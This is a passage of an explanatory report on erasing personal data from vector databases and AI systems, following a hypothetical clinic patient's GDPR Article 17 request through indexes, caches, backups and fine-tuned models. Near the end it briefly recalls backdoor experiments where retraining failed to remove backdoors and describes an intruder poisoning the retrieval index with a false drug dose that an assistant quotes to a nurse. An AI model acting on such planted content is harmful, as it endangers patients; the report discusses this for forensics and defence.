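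### Why rebuilding changed nothing

Mukkuzhi and colleagues then rebuilt the index from the remaining records and found the same median drift, 0.1522. The rebuilt index never held the deleted record, so apart from random choices during construction, it is the comparison their definition calls for. They conclude from the unchanged figure that even a rebuild can't remove the deleted record's influence, but the figure suggests that ordinary deletion had already produced the same results as never adding the record.

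Another test has a similar weakness. After the researchers added 2,500 records close to a deleted one, the search results no longer resembled the original ranking. The researchers describe this as the deleted record's influence growing stronger, but 2,500 new records on the same subject would push older ones out of the top five in any working search system.

The paper's proposed repair reduced the drift to 0.0012. It saves the state of the neighbouring links before adding a record and restores that state at deletion. This might well bring an index closer to one that never held the record, but it can't explain such a low figure on the original measure. If the repair removes the target from the top five, the formula above requires a replacement at a distance of only

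5 × 0.0012 = 0.006

from the target, which means an almost identical vector. The same records had drifted by 0.1522 without the repair, so near-duplicates weren't generally available.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers may have compared the repaired index with one that had never held the record. That would be the right test, but they would then need to measure ordinary deletion the same way. Or the target may still have been among the results, which would mean the deletion had failed.

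The privacy risk also looks small. The attack detected a deletion 61.1% of the time with five queries, and the attacker needs results from before the deletion for comparison. Anyone with those results would already have seen the record at the top of them.

Deleted records could still influence searches. A deleted vector's old links could change which approximate results a search finds, especially in a large index where searches often miss true neighbours. Any such effect was probably small with 500 records and a search that kept 64 candidates. *Ghost Vectors* reports that 95% of result lists differed depending on whether records were marked as deleted or truly removed, but all of those queries targeted the deleted records, so the records themselves may account for many of the differences.

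### Four guarantees and how to test them

"Deleted" can mean any of four things, each of which needs its own test: searches no longer return the record, storage no longer holds it, nobody can recover it, or it does not affect later searches.

To confirm that a database no longer returns a deleted record, an administrator should request the record by its ID, then search with its exact text and a large k, using every account and every copy of the database that answers queries. Mukkuzhi and colleagues did most of this well, and no deleted record appeared in the top 40 results in their 270 trials across five systems. A company should also ask questions that the record used to answer, in case a cache still holds an old answer.

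To check whether deletion removes a record from storage, the administrator can add a test record with a known text and vector, delete it, wait for the vendor's stated cleanup time, and search the raw files for both. The search has to include logs, snapshots and any compressed version of the vector. Ghost Vectors ran the central part of this test on Chroma. Disk size is a poor substitute, because it can rise after a successful deletion and stay the same after the database reuses the space. Customers of a hosted service usually can't inspect the files, so they would have to rely on the provider or an outside auditor.

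To show that a deleted record is not recoverable, the administrator should restore a backup from before the deletion and try to read the record using only the keys that still exist. For encrypted data, the test must also show that no readable copy was ever written to disk and that no copy of the key survives. A failed inversion attack, which tries to reconstruct the record from its vector, is much weaker evidence because a better attack may succeed later. A company that relies on one anyway should compare the attack's output with what it produces from random vectors.

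To test whether a deleted record still influences searches, the tester builds two indexes by adding the same records in the same order, but also adds the target record to one and then deletes it. All random choices for the shared records must match, including the layers that HNSW assigns to them. The tester then sends the same queries to both indexes and compares the results. Repeating this with different random choices shows how much results vary between indexes that never held the target. The tester should decide beforehand how small a difference is acceptable, because failing to find a difference in a small test doesn't prove that there is none.

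The methods in this section provide different combinations of these guarantees:

| Method | Not returned | Not stored | Not recoverable | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Removal with link repair | Yes | In the live index, once the software overwrites the data | Not if older copies exist | Not necessarily |
| Full rebuild | Yes | In the live index, once the old files are gone | Not if older copies exist | Yes, apart from random differences |
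| Destroying the key to data encrypted from the start | Only if the software also marks the record | No, encrypted data remain | Yes | Not while the record stays in the graph |

Good link repair can make it harder to guarantee that an index matches one that never held the deleted vector. SPatch is designed to keep searches on the routes they took when the vector was present, because this preserves accuracy, but an index that never held the vector might have had different routes. A rebuild can also leave a trace if it reuses a compression codebook calculated partly from the deleted vectors. A flat index, which has no links and compares the query with every stored vector, avoids these problems if the vectors are uncompressed, but is practical only for small collections.

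For the mistaken €1,500 hotel limit, the company only needs to stop searches from returning the chunk, since nobody is harmed if the wrong number stays on a disk. For a patient's record or the annex on executives' allowances, it should also make sure that nobody can recover the text. It could encrypt the data from the start, mark the record as soon as somebody asks for deletion, destroy the key, and remove the remaining data at the next rebuild. Proving that the record has no influence on later searches would be expensive, and so far there is little evidence that going without this proof exposes anyone's information.

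## One erasure request followed through every copy

Suppose a patient, Ana Ruiz, asks a private clinic to delete everything its AI assistant holds about her. A year ago she saw a doctor there about migraines. She agreed that the clinic could load the doctor's one-page summary into the assistant and use it as training material, and she now withdraws that consent. Software has already split the summary into chunks, embedded them, quoted them in answers and used them to train a model. National law in this example requires the clinic to keep medical files for ten years.

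### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must erase a person's data "without undue delay" if any of six grounds applies:

- It no longer needs the data for the original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground for using the data.
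- The person successfully objects to the use.
- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Ana relies on the second. There are also five exceptions, for freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Each applies only as far as the controller needs the data for that purpose, so the clinic has to decide copy by copy. The ten-year rule lets the clinic keep the medical file but probably doesn't cover the assistant's copies, because the law requires a file but doesn't require a searchable duplicate of it.

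The clinic has a month to answer, or up to three if it tells Ana it needs longer. It must explain why it is keeping the file and tell her she can complain to the regulator.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, reviewed how organisations handle erasure requests. Its report, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), collects findings from 32 authorities and answers from 764 of the 7,943 organisations they contacted. Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. That may be generous, because one suggested reason for the low response was that some organisations had no procedure to describe. Among those that answered, one thought that personal data in emails didn't count, and some believed that closing a user's account was the same as erasing their data.

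### What regulators have punished

*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) analyses 205 enforcement decisions on Article 17 from the GDPR's first five years. Most concerned how the organisation handled the request. In 54 cases the organisation never replied, in 25 it replied late, and in 78 it misjudged the exceptions. Google and Spotify were right to refuse certain requests, but regulators fined them for explaining the refusals badly. In 17 cases the organisation told the person it had erased the data when it had done nothing.

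Only 15 decisions involved systems that couldn't delete properly, and 5 involved a deletion that didn't reach every system. These counts don't show that such failures are rare, because Ana will notice if nobody answers her but can't see a vector left in an index.

Sun and colleagues then looked at 40 decisions from the sixth year and found that 32 closely resembled an earlier one. They conclude that organisations could have avoided 80% of the violations by learning from past cases. But the comparison shows only that similar violations had happened before, and organisations that knew about them might still have repeated them.

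They also advise organisations to lean towards granting erasure requests, because they found no case in which a regulator punished anyone for erasing too much. A clinic shouldn't follow this advice with medical files, since the laws that require clinics to keep those files have their own regulators and penalties.

### Whether an embedding is personal data

The clinic might argue that a list of 1,024 numbers isn't about anybody, so Article 17 doesn't cover it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, sets out a general test that can be applied to embeddings. The test is whether the information relates to a person and whether someone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The answer can differ from one holder to another, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025).

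For the clinic, the vectors are almost certainly personal data. They represent a text about Ana, and the database stores her record number beside them. Removing the number wouldn't change that, because the clinic could take the summary still in her medical file, embed it again and see which stored vectors match.

A company that hosts the index for the clinic can't call the vectors anonymous either, even if it never sees the text. According to the EDPB, a company that processes data for a customer has to judge whether the data are anonymous from the customer's perspective.

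The argument that the vectors are anonymous is stronger when an independent research institute receives only the vectors and uses them for its own purposes. If the chunks are long and the institute doesn't know which embedding model made them, current inversion attacks might reveal little more than the topic of the text. For the vectors to count as anonymous, the risk of identification only has to be insignificant in practice, not zero.

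The draft makes that hard to establish, though. The institute has to consider whether hackers or dishonest employees could get the vectors, and it can't assume that nobody has a motive. An attack can count even if it identifies only one person in a large collection, provided the attacker can tell which result is right. Data that are anonymous today can become personal again as attacks improve, and inversion attacks have improved quickly since 2023.

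The law may also change. Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* notes that EU institutions were still negotiating reforms to core GDPR concepts when the draft guidelines came out.

### Finding the copies

Ana's summary became three chunks, and only the first contains her name. The second begins "The patient stopped taking the tablets", and the third gives the date of the next appointment. An administrator who searches for "Ruiz" finds only the first. Searching for vectors that match the summary would find all three, but would probably miss an answer or a memory that contains the same facts in different words.

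The clinic therefore needs a link from the summary to everything made from it, and software has to record that link when it makes each copy. This table shows how such links would help with Ana's request:

| Copy | How the clinic finds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Medical file | Patient number | Keeps it, as the law requires |
| Three chunks and their vectors | Record number stored with each chunk | Deletes them, then makes sure the data leave storage |
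| Two replicas of the index | The database's list of servers | Checks that the deletion reached both |
| Cached answers | List of chunks behind each answer | Deletes them, or clears the whole cache |
| Agent memories | List of sources saved with each memory | Deletes them, or rewrites any that mix several patients |
| Logs | Chunk numbers in each entry | Removes the text and keeps a bare record of the event |
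| Backups | Date of each backup | Lets them expire, and repeats the deletion after any restore |
| Five training examples | Link from each example to the summary | Removes them, including any copies a contractor holds |
| Fine-tuned model | Record of which training set produced it | Trains it again without the examples |

Darapaneni and colleagues propose such a chain of records, running from the source data through retrieval and inference to any action an AI agent takes. It includes an entry each time one agent hands work to another. Without those entries, the clinic wouldn't know that its booking agent had passed Ana's diagnosis to a billing agent.

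Failing to link data to the people it describes can be expensive. Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web but didn't label them by person. When Europeans asked it to delete their pictures, it told them to send a photograph so that it could look for matches. Several regulators objected to this, among other things, and Sun and colleagues report that the fines came to more than €40 million.

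The order of deletion matters too. If the law had allowed the clinic to erase the medical file, the clinic should have erased it last, because the file holds the number and the text needed to find the other copies.

### How hard a thorough deletion is

Sun and colleagues tested deletion in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, with 36 million posts from a programmers' forum. Its ordinary delete command left copies in six places, including caches, replicas and backups. Elasticsearch had no command for removing one person's data from a cache, a backup or a log, so the team wrote about 450 lines of code to clean each place separately.

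Most of this was quick. Clearing the caches took about 10 milliseconds and cut the search engine's speed to between 50% and 60% of normal, but the speed recovered within 8 seconds. Backups took the longest, about 24 minutes, because the software had to restore the whole backup on another server, delete the data there and make a new backup.

The command that rewrites the main files without the deleted items finished in under a millisecond, which is hardly enough time to rewrite any part of a 33-gigabyte collection. It may have skipped the files because so few of their items had been deleted. A clinic that uses this method should search the files afterwards for the deleted text.

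### Backups and proof

Half of the authorities in the EDPB review raised concerns about backups. Many organisations excluded them from erasure entirely without giving a reason. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always wise, because a clinic hit by ransomware, for example, needs an intact one. When an organisation leaves a backup unchanged, the EDPB expects it to keep track of erasure requests and reapply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores from that backup.

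Suppose the clinic makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 90 days. It deletes Ana's chunks on day 5, so the last backup that contains them dates from day 4 and expires on day 94. If ransomware forces the clinic to restore the backup from day 3, her chunks return, and the software has to delete them again. It can do this only if the list of deletions is stored outside the backup, because a list inside it would also go back to day 3 and lose her entry.

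The list should contain record numbers and dates but no names or diagnoses. Sun and colleagues mention a Belgian organisation that the regulator reprimanded for logging too much about erasure requests. Ana's entry can be deleted once the last backup has expired.

Whether 94 days is "without undue delay" is unsettled. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what the phrase means for backups. In non-binding recommendations, it also advises organisations to check that erasure has happened and be able to demonstrate it, and lists as good practice using software that automatically records each deletion.

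*Ghost Vectors*, a study in which Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered deleted vectors from disk, describes a stricter rule. It says the EDPB's Guidelines 05/2019 require erasure to be "verifiable and irreversible" and to reach every storage layer, including backups. But it cites the guidelines under the wrong title. They are actually the *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* in search engine cases, which the law firm GVZH summarises as guidance on requests to remove search results, so they are an unlikely source for a rule about backups. Neither adjective appears in Article 17, and the EDPB described the question as open in 2026, which it probably would not have done if it had settled the matter in 2019.

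The stricter rule may still be good engineering, but the clinic should not tell Ana or its own lawyers that the EDPB has already established it.

### Training the model again

Deleting Ana's five training examples doesn't change the model, so the clinic has to retrain it without them. The clinic fine-tuned a model that somebody else had built, so it only has to repeat the fine-tuning from the original model. With a few thousand examples this is usually affordable, provided the clinic has kept the original model and the rest of the training set.

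For a developer that trains a large model from scratch, one request could mean repeating months of work. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that reduces this work, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers. Each example influences only one model, so deleting it requires retraining only that model.

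With ten equal shards, and assuming that the cost of training grows in line with the amount of data, one deletion costs

1/10 = 10%

of a full retraining, a saving of 90%. SISA also saves copies of each model as training proceeds, so the developer can restart from just before the deleted example and save a little more.

The saving depends on where Ana's examples are. If software scattered her five examples at random, they would on average affect

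10 × (1 − 0.9^5) ≈ 4.1

shards, and the saving would fall to 59%. Putting all of a patient's examples in the same shard avoids this. If twenty patients in random shards asked at once, they would affect about 8.8 shards, and the developer might as well retrain everything.

SISA has other drawbacks. Each model learns from a tenth of the data, so it may be less accurate, and the developer has to run ten models for every answer. SISA works best for tasks such as sorting scans into categories, where the developer can use the models' most common answer, because ten differently worded paragraphs are much harder to combine.

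### Removing a fact or hiding it

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model without retraining it from scratch. A developer might train the model a little further so that it refuses questions about Ana or gives a different answer. This is quick, but the model may still hold the information and produce it when somebody words the question differently.

In the backdoor experiments described earlier, further training didn't always remove a backdoor, even when the training targeted it directly. That gives some reason for doubt, although a backdoor is a learned behaviour rather than a fact about a patient.

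A good test would compare the unlearned model with one trained without Ana's examples. The EDPB suggests a similar check for whether an inference depends on a person's data, which compares the inferences drawn with and without that person's record. If both models predict that a patient taking a certain drug has migraines, the prediction comes from general medical knowledge. If only the unlearned model connects migraines with Ana Ruiz, it still contains that information about her.

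The tester should also train both models briefly on other patients' records and repeat the questions. If the unlearned model gives Ana's diagnosis again but the other model never does, the unlearning hid the diagnosis without removing it.

### What regulators say about trained models

EU regulators don't assume that a model is anonymous just because nobody can open it and read a record. The EDPB's anonymisation draft treats a model as data that people can query with prompts. If a prompt reveals information about a particular person that comes from their record and could affect their rights or interests, the model fails one of the three criteria for anonymity. The developer must then examine whether anyone could identify that person.

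The EDPB had already issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. Euronews (2024) reported that the opinion leaves national authorities to judge each case and bars developers from deploying models built with illegally processed data. Ana withdrew her consent only after the clinic had trained its model, so this bar wouldn't apply if her consent was valid at the time of training.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, was open for comment until October 30. The EDPB concedes that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology. If a developer accidentally scrapes sensitive data, such as health information, the EDPB expects the developer to delete the data from the training set, make the model resist attempts to extract them, filter its output and keep monitoring it. According to the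 law firm REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, the draft also mentions unlearning.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the admission but argues that the EDPB doesn't always adjust its requirements to match. The criticism is somewhat convincing for a company that scraped billions of pages and can't tell whose data it holds, but much less so for Ana's clinic, which chose her summary, knows which five examples came from it and can afford to retrain. The clinic also can't rely on the more lenient treatment of accidental scraping, because it deliberately trained on her health data. It could reasonably use an output filter while it retrains, but the filter leaves the information in the weights.

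### Keeping personal facts out of training

Some developers argue for keeping personal facts in a searchable store and never training on them. This would have helped the clinic a great deal by removing the last two rows of the table, the training examples and the model, which include the only step that requires retraining.

The other seven rows would remain. The assistant would still have copied Ana's diagnosis into answers, memories, logs and backups. Most of the failures Sun and colleagues describe happened in ordinary databases without any AI.

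Facts in the store can also enter a model later. If the clinic trains next year's model on the assistant's old conversations, the answers that quoted Ana's summary become training examples. The same happens if the clinic trains a model to use retrieved passages and the examples include passages about real patients. The clinic would have to exclude personal data from both sets of training data, or record which patients each conversation mentions.

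A searchable store holds Ana's summary as plain text, so an intruder who opens the database can read it immediately, whereas extracting it from a model takes skill and may fail. The store is still the better choice for facts that someone may later ask the clinic to erase, as long as the clinic controls who can read the store.

### When a copy is also evidence

Suppose that three weeks before Ana's request, someone got into her account on the clinic's website and sent a message containing a false dose for a migraine drug. The assistant indexed the message and quoted the dose to a nurse. Investigators need the message, the search log and the answer the nurse saw, but all three contain Ana's data and she wants them deleted.

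Nobody wants the false dose to stay in the live index, so the clinic should remove it whatever happens with the request. The only disagreement is whether investigators may keep a separate copy, which they have to make before anyone deletes the original.

Article 17 allows the clinic to keep what it needs for legal claims or to meet an obligation under EU or national law. This would cover the message and the log entries around it, but not Ana's migraine summary if that played no part in the attack. The EDPB found that some organisations assume the exceptions apply automatically and don't protect the data they keep. It suggests separating such data from other systems or formally restricting its use. The clinic could put the evidence in an archive that only the investigators can open, and replace Ana's name with a code wherever her identity doesn't matter.

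If the clinic deletes the message and keeps only its hash, nobody can find out what dose it recommended. The clinic could instead keep the full text of all retrieved passages for a short time, perhaps 30 days, and after that only chunk numbers and hashes. An attack discovered after the text is deleted would be much harder to trace.

A poisoned model raises the same question. If the false dose had reached the training set, investigators might want to keep the old weights, which were also influenced by Ana's summary. Retraining gives the clinic a clean model, but Ana's data aren't fully erased until the clinic destroys the old one.

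Courts can also order a company to keep data it would normally delete. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs for a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, according to the software vendor CyberWerkSuite. An American order wouldn't by itself meet the GDPR's exception for legal obligations, which covers only the law of the EU and its member states. The exception for legal claims might apply.

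Both exceptions end once the investigation and any court case are over. The clinic then has no reason to keep Ana's message, and Article 17 applies to the archive too. Somebody has to be responsible for checking when this happens, because Ana may not know that the archive exists.
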